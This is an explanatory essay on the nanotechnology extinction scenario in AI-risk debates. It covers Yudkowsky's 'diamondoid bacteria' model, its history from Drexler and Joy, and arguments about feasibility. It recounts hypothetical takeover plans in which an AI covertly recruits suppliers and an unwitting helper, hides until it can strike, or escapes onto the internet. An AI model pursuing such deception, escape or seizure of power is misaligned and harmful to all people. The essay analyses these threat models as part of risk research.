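# Nanotechnology extinction scenarios in arguments about AI risk, and whether to keep using them

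## What the nanotechnology scenario says

In the nanotechnology scenario, an advanced AI invents self-replicating machines of molecular size and uses them to kill all humans. Nobody has built such machines, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could. Newcomers to debates about AI risk often ask how a computer program, however clever, could kill everyone, and this story became a familiar reply. Some writers on AI risk regard it as a fair illustration, but others, including some who share the underlying worry, think it harms the argument.

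The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) will kill everyone. Point 2 begins with the general claim that a system with enough cognitive power and a reasonably wide channel for affecting the world could, without much difficulty, gain overwhelming capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure.

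Nanotechnology serves as the concrete example of how an AI could cause human extinction. An AI with internet access gets commercial suppliers and an unwitting human helper to produce a first, crude molecular factory. The factory builds better machines, which Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air, spread across the world unnoticed, and kill everyone at the same moment.

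Yudkowsky calls this plan his "lower-bound model" of how a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) would kill everyone. He means that it could do at least this well, and would probably find something better. He picked nanotechnology because he thinks earlier technical analysis had already shown that physics permits this much. His claim therefore allows for a real AI acting differently, but it does require that a superintelligence could carry out the plan. If none could, the general claim that a superintelligence could kill everyone would need another example to support it.

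An AI that killed everyone while it still ran on power stations that people maintain would soon stop running. Machines that replicate using sunlight and air would solve this problem, because they could both kill people and supply the AI with a new industrial base.

*AGI Ruin* also uses nanotechnology as a measure of an AI's power in points 3, 6 and 11, so removing the story in point 2 would not remove nanotechnology from the essay. In point 3, the ability to build a molecular system is one sign that an AI has reached the level of intelligence at which a single mistake is fatal. In point 6, Yudkowsky's stock example of an act strong enough to stop rival developers is using nanomachines to destroy the world's AI chips, which he says he does not advocate. In point 11, building nanotechnology is his example of a task that an AI could not learn through a million harmless failures, so its good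 behaviour would have to carry over from safer training.

### Molecular nanotechnology and the kind that exists

In ordinary scientific use, "nanotechnology" is a much broader term. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, defines it as the understanding and control of matter at dimensions of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a short June 2015 review by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, lists several technologies that fit this definition but have nothing to do with the scenario. They include nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, and DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves in solution into designed shapes. They also include scanning probe microscopes, which can pick up single atoms and set them down elsewhere. IBM researchers once used one to spell out the company's name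 on a surface. None of these technologies allows programmable manufacture of objects large enough to see.

The 2015 US federal budget included more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, yet GiveWell found no focused research effort aimed at programmable nanotechnology. So an expert who says that nanotechnology is a mature field and an expert who says that it does not exist may both be right, because they are using the word for different things.

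Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed ability to build complex objects by positioning molecules or atoms under programmed control. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The proposal centers on the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that builds other structures, possibly including copies of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey by two researchers who support the idea, reprints Drexler's description of an assembler as a box of about a million atoms with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape of instructions, conveyors bring in raw molecules, and the arm adds them to an unfinished structure piece by piece.

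The arm performs mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts instead of letting them collide at random. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of LEGO bricks and hoping that some lock together. Living cells do better, because they join ready-made pieces (amino acids) in a specified order to form proteins. Mechanosynthesis would be like picking up each brick and putting it exactly where one wants it.

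Drexler came to favour "nanofactories", which are desktop-sized or larger and contain fixed arrays of tiny devices, over free-moving assemblers. He told GiveWell that he regards his analysis of nanofactories as the more certain. Both proposals count as molecular nanotechnology in the sense above, but the scenario needs more than a nanofactory, because its machines have to work in the open, get their own energy and materials, and multiply there.

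"Diamondoid" has two meanings, which has caused some confusion. In chemistry, diamondoids are a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, the smallest of which is adamantane. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology use the word for any very stiff, strong nanoscale material, whether or not it chemically resembles diamond. Yudkowsky appears to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", which doesn't refer to a real organism. It suggests machines that are as small as bacteria and multiply like them, but have parts far stronger than protein.

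Grey goo is an older and cruder scenario than Yudkowsky's. In it, runaway self-replicating machines consume the living world to make more of themselves, and the replication itself kills people. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI directs the machines, and they multiply only as a means to an attack. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for a mixed case, in which an AI's machines wipe people out incidentally while harvesting the Earth's resources. Drexler told GiveWell that grey goo could not happen by accident and would require deliberate design. That reassures people who fear a laboratory accident but does little to reassure those who fear a hostile designer, such as the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario.

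### Why self-replication carries the story

A single assembler would be nearly useless because it would build so slowly. Drexler supposed that an assembler could place a million atoms per second. At that rate, one assembler would need more than a trillion years to build a kilogram of carbon, which contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms.

Copying changes the result completely. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler estimates that a complete replicator, with several arms, a tape reader and a simple computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms. He rounds this up to a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms per second the machine then copies itself in 1,000 seconds, a little under seventeen minutes, which he notes is about the time a bacterium takes under good conditions. If every copy goes on copying, the number of machines after *t* seconds is

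N = 2^(t/1000).

If a machine and all its copies each make a new copy every 1,000 seconds, their number doubles 36 times in ten hours, so one machine becomes 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736. If only the original machine could make copies, it would make 36 in the same time.

If the atoms are carbon, each replicator weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and the 69 billion machines together weigh less than two milligrams. Their total weight reaches a kilogram after 56 doublings, in under sixteen hours, whereas the lone assembler would have needed a trillion years to make that much. It passes a tonne after 66 doublings, or a little over eighteen hours, which agrees with Drexler's "less than a day". This conclusion doesn't depend much on his guess about speed. If each copy took ten times as long, the total would pass a tonne in about eight days.

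By the same formula, the machines would outweigh the Earth after 138 doublings, about 38 hours from the start. The formula gives this unrealistic result because it ignores supplies. It assumes unlimited raw material and energy, and some way to get rid of the heat the work produces. Bacteria double about as fast as Drexler's machine, but they run out of food long before they could bury the planet. Drexler acknowledged that assemblers need materials, energy and instructions, and his replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals. Freitas and Merkle describe a later version in which the machines sit in a special chemical bath and can multiply only while the chemicals last. Retellings tend to leave out the bottle and the limit it places on growth.

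In Yudkowsky's version, the machines must gather carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air and get their power from sunlight. How quickly they could do this depends on physical limits, which advocates and sceptics disagree about. These limits constrain grey goo more than a targeted attack, because killing people would take a far smaller mass of machines than consuming the biosphere. But the limits still determine whether a targeted attack would take days or years, and therefore whether anybody would notice in time.

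### Novel, illustration and forecast

People who argue about the scenario often disagree about what sort of thing it is. Fiction has long featured self-replicating machines that displace living creatures, and Freitas and Merkle trace the fear of them through every decade from the 1910s. In one story they quote, automatic factories send out teams to find the planet's last scrap of raw material. A novelist doesn't have to estimate how likely any of this is, and complaining that the factories are improbable would miss the point of the book.

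A scenario used to illustrate an argument shows how a general claim could come true, so it has to be possible but need not be likely. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that the extinction story in their book is this kind of scenario. In *Resources for Part II*, another page of the supplement, they write that it "isn't a prediction" and that a few plausible-looking choices are enough to make any particular path very improbable. (Ten independent steps that are each 80 per cent likely have a joint probability of about 11 per cent.) In *Why did you pick this setup?* they say that their case depends on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of the story.

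Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that forecasters often put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 somewhere between 0 and 10 per cent. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher with a relevant doctorate makes a "wild guess" that advanced nanotechnology has a 1 to 2 per cent chance of arriving within a couple of decades without help from transformative AI. Neither figure gives the probability of the nanotechnology scenario, which requires a capable AI, the technology and a decision to use it against everyone.

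Authors present the nanotechnology scenario sometimes as an illustration and sometimes as a forecast. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the technologies at the end of their book "speculative, in a sense", but also present the ending as their best guess about what is physically possible. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they write that a superintelligence would most likely find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, and that humanity would then lose, but they add that this guess is not critical to their argument. On the most charitable reading, they forecast a level of power and use nanotechnology to illustrate it. That position is coherent, and evidence against one particular molecular machine does not refute it. But if someone doubts that an early superintelligence would have so much power, Yudkowsky and Soares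 cannot reply that the whole scenario is an illustration.

### What leaving it out could mean

Proposals to exclude the scenario are ambiguous too, because there are several places from which one might exclude it.

The most familiar proposal is to leave nanotechnology out of public advocacy, such as books, articles and talks about AI risk. Participants in *For FAI*, a 2013 thread on the forum LessWrong ("FAI" stands for "friendly AI"), debated whether molecular nanotechnology was the best example to lead with. One replied that he had always taken it as just one of a dozen powerful technologies that an AI might use. Yudkowsky and Soares have since partly left it out. The takeover in their book does not assume that the AI has a general ability to manufacture with atomic precision, and they moved the long technical defence of nanotechnology to the website. Tiny molecular machines do appear in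 the book's ending, once the AI is pushing its technology towards physical limits.

People who draw up threat lists for research and policy have to decide whether to include nanotechnology. Vermeer's RAND team set out to test whether AI could cause human extinction. He mentions takeover by nanotechnology as the most extreme claim in circulation, but the team analysed only nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Even without nanotechnology, the team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. By contrast, *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* very tentatively proposes that two or three people should be spending at least half their time on the subject within three years.

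Developers could also exclude essays such as *AGI Ruin* from the text they use to train language models. Much of that text comes from the internet, where these essays are freely available. They might do this to withhold dangerous ideas from a model, or to keep it from learning that AIs are the kind of thing that kills people.

These decisions call for different evidence, and nobody has to make them all the same way. How audiences react is relevant to advocacy, but it doesn't justify a government analyst ignoring a real threat. Whether assemblers are feasible matters a great deal to the analyst, but hardly at all to a developer who worries about what a model learns from stories.

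Four positions recur in the dispute. Some people defend the scenario as a fair illustration, because a superintelligence could do at least this well and physics seems to allow it. Sceptics about the technology reply that the scenario shouldn't be assumed possible, because little of the technology has been built and many obstacles remain between a design and a working machine. Others accept that AI could kill everyone but would make the argument without nanotechnology, using routes that require the listener to believe less. And some critics hold that, whether or not assemblers are possible, this kind of speculation draws the field's attention and effort away from harms for which there is better evidence.

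## How molecular machines entered arguments about AI

In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation* (1986), "Engines of Destruction", Eric Drexler named replicating assemblers and thinking machines together as threats to people and to life on Earth. But he presented them as two separate threats, and either could arrive without the other.

In that chapter, assemblers do ecological harm. In a passage that Joy later quoted in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Drexler imagines artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time, that crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. He also imagines tough artificial "bacteria" that eat almost anything, spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. The machines displace the living things that people need to survive, so people die even if nobody intended it.

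Drexler also expected AI to speed up the engineering of molecular machines, so that idea is as old as the popular idea of the assembler. The nanotechnology scenario adds an AI that would use the machines for its own purposes, which took more than twenty years to become a standard part of the argument.

### Joy's separate dangers

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a wider public in an April 2000 article for Wired magazine. He had read Drexler in the mid-1980s and come away calm, because the abundance Drexler described made present problems seem less pressing. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical. Joy reread Drexler and now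 thought the breakthrough leading to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years.

Progress in molecular circuits is weak evidence that a machine able to copy itself is near, because a molecule that works as a switch doesn't pick up other molecules or build anything.

Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because he thought all of them could produce things that copy themselves, so that one robot could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also argued that nuclear weapons had been hard to make because they needed rare materials and protected information, but that the new technologies would need only knowledge, so small groups could cause mass destruction. With nanotechnology, he therefore feared that terrorists or soldiers would release a replicator on purpose, or that laboratory workers would release one by mistake.

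His intelligent robots do their damage without molecular weapons and without setting out to kill. He took one scenario from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which robot industries compete for matter, energy and space until people can no longer afford to stay alive. He took another from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, in which people might come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide.

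Joy thought people would develop nanotechnology without needing AI and then use it to build AI, the reverse of the order in today's scenario. He had expected computer chips to stop improving at their usual rate around 2010, but he had come to think that molecular electronics would sustain that rate for another thirty years and make computers a million times as powerful by 2030. That would be enough computing power for the intelligent robots that Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted.

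### The race to build AI first

Joy responded to his fears by calling for great caution. A year earlier, Yudkowsky, then nineteen, had concluded from similar fears that somebody should build a superintelligence as fast as possible.

In *Nanotechnology*, a message of November 1996, Yudkowsky told an admirer of the technology that intelligence enhancement was "far more powerful". By the beginning of 1999, though, he thought nanotechnology would probably come first. In *Major Technologies*, a message to a transhumanist mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted that the first applications of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive". He expected that naive researchers would publish what they knew and that someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo.

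Yudkowsky named grey goo, or a nuclear war provoked by a nanotechnology threat, as the "most probable kill". His best hope was a seed AI, one that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly improves its own design. He also proposed that laboratory researchers work in groups of three and submit to truth tests. Ideally, though he thought this unlikely, they would keep the equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon. Billy Brown, another member of the list, objected within hours. Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: Major Technologies*, quotes him as saying that people at the Foresight Institute did not take grey goo lightly and had thought a good deal about how to avoid it. Drexler had started the institute in the 1980s to prepare society for such technologies.

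By August, Yudkowsky was more worried about weapons than about goo. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading* (1999), he expected "military attack goo" three months after nanotechnology was developed and shields against ordinary grey goo after a year, but he never expected a shield against the military kind. He thought that if a company developed the technology, the US government would probably confiscate it, and the outcome would be either a dictatorship or a war started and fought by people.

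In the same message he compared the two technologies as weapons. He wrote that they had equal destructive power, but "an AI can have a conscience". His correspondent, who used the name den Otter, thought a superintelligence far more dangerous, because it could keep inventing new attacks, while goo was stupid and people could trick or avoid it. In a parenthesis, den Otter made an exception for goo controlled by a superintelligence, but added that a superintelligence wouldn't bother with such primitive technology. This 1999 exchange therefore included the combination on which today's scenario depends.

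In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a strategy for reaching the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He thought AI was the best candidate for achieving it and nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, so he argued that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology". The plan called for a non-profit Singularity Institute, which he and others set up in July 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Garfinkel's understanding, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), is that fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the case for founding it. The institute's leaders now warn against building superintelligence, but it began as an attempt to build one quickly, partly as a defence against molecular machines.

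### What Yudkowsky predicted for 2010

In 2025 the Guardian reported that Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The date comes from an essay he last revised when he was about twenty, which Garfinkel quotes at length. In it Yudkowsky described advances of the time, such as machines that make DNA to order and probes that place single atoms. He believed that Drexler's estimate was then 2013, and wrote, "My own guess would be no later than 2010".

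That is a guess about when nanotechnology will arrive. He also calls deliberate misuse a "virtual certainty" and says the technology is powerful enough to destroy the planet. But he gives no year for extinction. His best guess is that matters will reach a crisis soon, though he allows for several cycles of war and recovery before extinction.

*The Plan to Singularity* also gives 2010 as its target for finishing a seed AI. Yudkowsky's dates for a catastrophe were different. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces another of his messages from early 1999, in which he expects a "nanowar" before 2015, and possibly as early as 2003. His realistic date for a self-improving AI is 2020, so by his own estimates the war would come first, which explains his hurry.

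| Where the date appears | What it is a date for | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Essay that Garfinkel quotes | Arrival of nanotechnology | No later than 2010 |
| *The Plan to Singularity* | Target for completing a seed AI | 2010, preferably 2005 |
| *Major Technologies* | The outcome, good or bad | 2025, with a range of 2005 to 2040 |
| Message in the satirical post | War with nanotechnology | Before 2015, at the earliest 2003 |

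The Guardian's version therefore combines an arrival date with an expectation of disaster that Yudkowsky did hold. It gets the forecast wrong but does not wildly distort his outlook. In the message reproduced in the satirical post, he gives humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of making it. The post turns this into at least a 70 per cent chance that nanotechnology causes human extinction, which is too strong because his figure covers every way that humanity might fail.

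He didn't become more cautious straight away. In early 2001, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he wrote that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected. On his website, he now asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person whose opinions he does not share.

Garfinkel thinks the episode is still relevant because Yudkowsky's belief then closely resembles his present one about AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky was unusually confident that an emerging technology would soon bring doom. Garfinkel admits that he deliberately chose bad examples and that a full survey would be more favorable to Yudkowsky. The failed forecast is a fair reason to distrust Yudkowsky's sense of timing, but it has much less bearing on whether a superintelligence could build molecular machines, since in 1999 he was predicting what human researchers would do.

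### From rescuer to attacker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also treated the technologies as separate dangers at first. The abstract of Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*, lists nanotechnology systems and machine intelligence as transforming technologies that bring unprecedented opportunities and risks. He favoured getting superintelligence early. In a passage that the satirical post quotes, he argues that superintelligence would make nanotechnology progress much faster, and so shorten the dangerous interval between the first harmful replicators and adequate defences. Getting nanotechnology first, he argues, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

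In Yudkowsky's 1999 timetable, attack goo comes three months after the first assembler and shields come after a year, which leaves people defenceless for nine months. If a superintelligence made all the research ten times as fast, that gap would shrink to about four weeks. Faster research helps only if a defence is possible. Yudkowsky thought there would never be one against military goo, so on his view faster research would not shorten the gap, and safety depended on a friendly AI being built before the weapons were.

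Bostrom counted it as a benefit that AI would bring nanotechnology sooner, but the same premise is alarming if the AI does not share human aims. In 1999, Yudkowsky preferred AI to nanotechnology because an AI might have a conscience. As Garfinkel describes his later writing on his early mistakes, Yudkowsky decided that the main fault in his old plans was ignoring how hard and how important it is to make an AI share human aims. Once he stopped expecting a conscience to come easily, he came to see AI as the main danger. He still believed that molecular machines were possible and extremely powerful, and he now expected that a hostile AI would use them.

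In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Garfinkel reports that Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on the size of the jump, and that Yudkowsky suggested that once the AI had the relevant nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Garfinkel considers this an extreme forecast with very weak support.

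Self-replication could explain a rise of twenty orders of magnitude, which is about 66 doublings. Drexler's imagined replicator would double that many times in under a day, and a full week would allow two and a half hours for each doubling. The arithmetic would hold if output grew in step with the number of machines. But it assumes that the AI already has a working replicator and that its supplies never run short, and sceptics dispute both assumptions.

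Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" gave the fullest early account of an AI that makes its own nanotechnology. It appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology to answer the objection that a program has no hands. He argues that a mind that thinks much faster than people do would find it painfully slow to work through them, so it would look for a faster way to act on the physical world. Molecular nanotechnology is his main example. In the same collection, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder discuss nanotechnology as a danger in its own right, with people as its users.

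The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, also treated the dangers separately when it surveyed participants at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. It asked them for one estimate of the risk of extinction from nanotechnology weapons and another for superintelligent AI. Attendees had already decided that the subject deserved their time, so their answers are a poor guide to what scientists in general believe. The estimates are also hard to interpret because someone who expected an AI to kill everyone with nanotechnology could reasonably have counted that outcome under either heading, or under both.

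Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the combined AI and nanotechnology scenario to a much larger readership. In his example of a takeover, the AI prepares in secret until it no longer needs to hide, then strikes, possibly with weapons it has made using nanotechnology. The book also treats nanotechnology as a separate threat. Bostrom repeats his 2002 argument that it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help with the dangers of nanotechnology and the reverse is not true.

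### The novels and short stories

Critics sometimes suggest that the scenario came out of science fiction. Some influence is on record, but it is narrower than that.

Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a 1983 short story that he expanded into a novel in 1985, predates *Engines of Creation*. A biologist makes his own blood cells intelligent and injects himself with them. They multiply, rebuild his body and then spread through the population, absorbing people more than killing them. The cells are both the superior minds and the tiny machines, so the story has no AI that first thinks and then builds. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge cited Bear in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a non-fiction essay that helped to popularize the idea of the Singularity, for a picture of major changes happening in a matter of hours. On this evidence, Vinge used Bear's work to illustrate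 the speed of change.

By Joy's own account, non-fiction had already alarmed him when fiction came to mind. As he thought over what Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec had written, he remembered Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a grieving molecular biologist releases a selective disease, and the Borg of *Star Trek*, a destructive hive of beings that are part living and part robot. He then wondered why such stories had not worried him sooner. The Borg also appear in the mailing-list exchange of August 1999, where den Otter uses them as a shared reference to explain how a superintelligence would adapt to every defence.

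Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002) is the best-known novel about runaway nanotechnology. Swarms of microscopic machines escape from a company's laboratory in the Nevada desert, reproduce, evolve and begin to hunt people. The swarms learn, but no superintelligence designed or directs them, so the plot is closer to Joy's laboratory accident than to Yudkowsky's attack. The novel also appeared too late to have inspired Joy's article or the forecasts of 1999. It may well have shaped how the public pictures nanotechnology, rather than the arguments about it.

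People in the AI debate have also written their own stories, including Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" (2008). In it, humans turn out to be living in a simulation and think far faster than the beings who run it. They work out the physics of the outside world from very little data, and eventually gain the power to act there through its molecular technology. Yudkowsky wants readers to side with the fast thinkers, then notice that people would be in the position of the slow ones if they built a superintelligence.

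In "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen describes an ordinary-seeming training run that produces a dangerous model. The model has read human writing about AIs that seize power, comes to identify with one of them, and escapes onto the internet. Branwen links many steps of the plot to real machine-learning research. Most of the suspense concerns how a program could escape and spread across computers, which doesn't require molecular machines.

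Both authors already held the views that their stories dramatize. Yudkowsky had been writing about AI and nanotechnology for more than a decade before "That Alien Message", so the story was not a source of his belief. It probably did more to help readers imagine a mind that finds humans slow.

### Why the separate worry faded

The forecast dates passed without anyone building an assembler. Yudkowsky's guess ran out in 2010, the date he attributed to Drexler passed in 2013, and Joy's twenty years ended in 2020. As late as 2015, GiveWell found no focused research effort towards the technology. The fear of nanotechnology as a danger separate from AI had always depended on human laboratories developing it, so each year without visible progress gave people less reason to rank it beside nuclear war or pandemics. Drexler's turn to fixed nanofactories also weakened the fear of an accident, since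 a laboratory using them would have no free-living replicator to release.

The lack of progress weakened arguments about AI much less. In those arguments a superintelligence does the research, and human chemists' failure to build an assembler in forty years doesn't settle what a much better mind could do. Someone who had stopped worrying about grey goo by 2010 could still find molecular machines plausible if an AI was building them. Writers on AI risk also still needed a way for an AI to manage without human infrastructure, and few other technologies could provide one.

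This explanation is an inference from the order of events, and there is a simpler one. Yudkowsky came to fear AI for reasons unrelated to the state of nanotechnology, and he may have kept nanotechnology in his arguments because it was the most powerful technology he knew of, and so the obvious tool for an AI to use. Both explanations are probably partly right.

The change made the claim harder to test. In 1999 anyone could check Yudkowsky's forecast by waiting eleven years, but a claim about what a superintelligence could build has no such deadline. Until a superintelligence exists, the evidence has to come from chemistry, physics, and research into how much of the work an AI could do by reasoning alone.

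## The case for using the scenario

Yudkowsky and Soares think that biology and physics already show, at least roughly, what a superintelligence could build. They argue this at length in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, and Yudkowsky argues it more briefly in *AGI Ruin*.

1. Living cells are self-replicating molecular machines, so such machines are possible.
2. Natural selection has left living things far short of what physics allows. Human engineers have already outdone it in places, as aircraft outperform birds.
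3. A superintelligence could search the designs that natural selection missed, and would search them faster and better than people can.
4. People have already worked out on paper how molecular machines could kill everyone.
5. A superintelligence could therefore do at least that much, and would probably find something better.

The case concludes with the lower-bound argument, which works like a prediction about chess. A weak player who spots a winning move for a grandmaster can expect her to win, even if she plays a different move that he doesn't understand, provided he is right that the move he spotted wins.

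### What living cells prove

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves. This is their reply to the many people who find it incredible that an AI could build such things. Many strains of algae double their numbers in ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two hours. Algae, like all cells, contain ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and join amino acids into whatever protein the instructions specify. Porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria all have essentially the same ribosomes, so general-purpose molecular factories already exist, at least for proteins.

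The word "machine" is literal here. In ATP synthase, the enzyme that supplies cells with usable energy, a flow of protons turns a rotor, much as water turns a mill wheel. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside nerve cells, walks along fibres at up to 200 steps per second.

The strongest part of the case is the comparison with biology. Living cells copy themselves using molecular machinery, which answers the blanket objection that self-replicating machines of molecular size must break some law of nature. Trees take the carbon in their wood from the air, which makes the use of air as a raw material seem less outlandish.

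But the existence of algae proves only that machines with the abilities of algae are possible, and algae don't kill everyone. The machines in the scenario must do what algae do and also things that no known organism does, so the argument needs a reason to think engineers could improve on biology by a wide margin.

### Designs that evolution missed

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that aircraft carry cargo ten thousand times as heavy as the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed of the fastest birds, and that transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. They also want to explain the gap, because otherwise a sceptic could suspect that flesh is weak for some unavoidable reason. Yudkowsky addressed that suspicion in a December 2023 comment on *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, a critical post on LessWrong. He wanted readers to see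 that something could move, live and repair itself while being as strong as diamond, without upsetting a "mystical balance" between life and strength.

Part of the explanation is that natural selection works slowly. If a mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage *s* in a population of *N*, its chance of ever spreading to everyone is about 2*s*, and the average time it takes, in generations, is about

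t = 2 ln(N) / s.

With a 3 per cent advantage, which is large for a mutation, and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the wait is 768 generations. (For a population of a million the authors give 2,763 generations. Their formula gives 921, and their figure matches an advantage of 1 per cent. The slip doesn't affect the point.)

Natural selection also can't start from scratch, because every new design begins as a copying error in an old one. A nerve that connects the giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck, loops around the main artery by the heart and goes back up, covering about fifteen feet. In fish, the same nerve took a direct route to the gills. As necks grew longer, the nerve stretched with them.

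Changes that help only in combination are even harder to evolve. If a useful structure needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, which is too rare for the combination to spread. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is why freely rotating wheels appear to have evolved only three times, each time as part of a molecular machine.

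They explain the weakness of protein in a similar way. Strong bonds link the amino acids in a protein chain, but the forces that fold the chain and hold it in shape, which they compare to static cling, are at least ten times weaker. Because these forces are weak, a random mutation often produces a slightly different protein that still works. In a rigid structure with strong bonds throughout, a random change would seldom produce anything useful. On this account, living things are made largely of weakly folded protein because it evolves easily, and an engineer who plans ahead could use something stronger.

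Chemists have objected to the static-cling comparison and, more seriously, to the idea that diamond-like machines would work. A computational protein engineer commented on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the same critical post that the comparison was "obviously incorrect as a matter of fact" but also a pretty good analogy.

The evolutionary argument persuasively explains why organisms are not optimal, but the aircraft comparison is less helpful. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples, engineers outdid biology with machines that cannot reproduce, such as aircraft and transistors. Aircraft beat birds at speed and cargo, but they do not heal or find their own food, and a large industry has to build and refuel them. The scenario needs machines that are much tougher than bacteria and can still live off sunlight and air. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that their account of evolution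 explains why no organism combines these traits. That leaves the combination possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone could achieve it.

### Calculations about machines nobody has built

Yudkowsky and Soares use engineers' calculations to estimate how far biology is from the limits. They begin with the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". Feynman allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information and calculated that every book in the world would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew that 100 atoms would be enough because DNA uses only about fifty per bit. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a model of how to forecast technology, since Feynman took an example from nature, did some rough physics and foresaw decades of miniaturization.

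Feynman got the direction right, but the authors also report that the storage element in a two-terabyte memory card is 0.6 millimetres per side and holds one fifty-seventh of Feynman's library. If it is a cube, it stores about 6,000 times less in a given volume than he calculated was possible. He could use his method to work out what physics would allow, but not how long engineers would need to get there, and more than sixty years have not been enough. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to shorten such waits greatly.

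They also describe a 1998 design by Robert Freitas for an artificial red blood cell, essentially a microscopic pressure tank made of diamond or corundum (the mineral that forms sapphires). Freitas calculated that the tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, but his design uses only 1,000. At that pressure, the cells would still deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural ones, roughly enough for someone to hold their breath for four hours. They acknowledge that this exact design might not work, but say that doubting one design is different from doubting that any design could carry hundreds of times more oxygen than blood does.

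Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler's technical book on molecular machines. Drexler chose designs that were easy to analyse over designs that would perform best. His computers, for instance, work by sliding diamond rods, because he could calculate the behaviour of rods more easily than that of electronic parts. In 1996 he and Ralph Merkle analysed a better system and estimated, less cautiously, that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation. *Nanosystems* also sketches a robot arm that would have needed millions of atoms, and a later atom-by-atom design needed only 2,596. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on this work for replicators that double in number every hour, run on sunlight and air, and have parts hard enough to cut through living cells.

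The supplement also suggests how someone might begin. Ribosomes make only proteins, but proteins can assemble other materials, as they do when an animal grows bone or a tree makes wood. Proteins could therefore serve as the first crude tools, which would make smaller and harder tools, and so on until a tool could place individual atoms. Natural selection would probably never produce an atom-placing arm, even if an engineer could easily build one, because a half-finished arm is useless to an organism. The supplement calls it "almost certainly possible" for genes to produce such a device. The whole sequence depends on this step, and the supplement gives less support for it than for any other.

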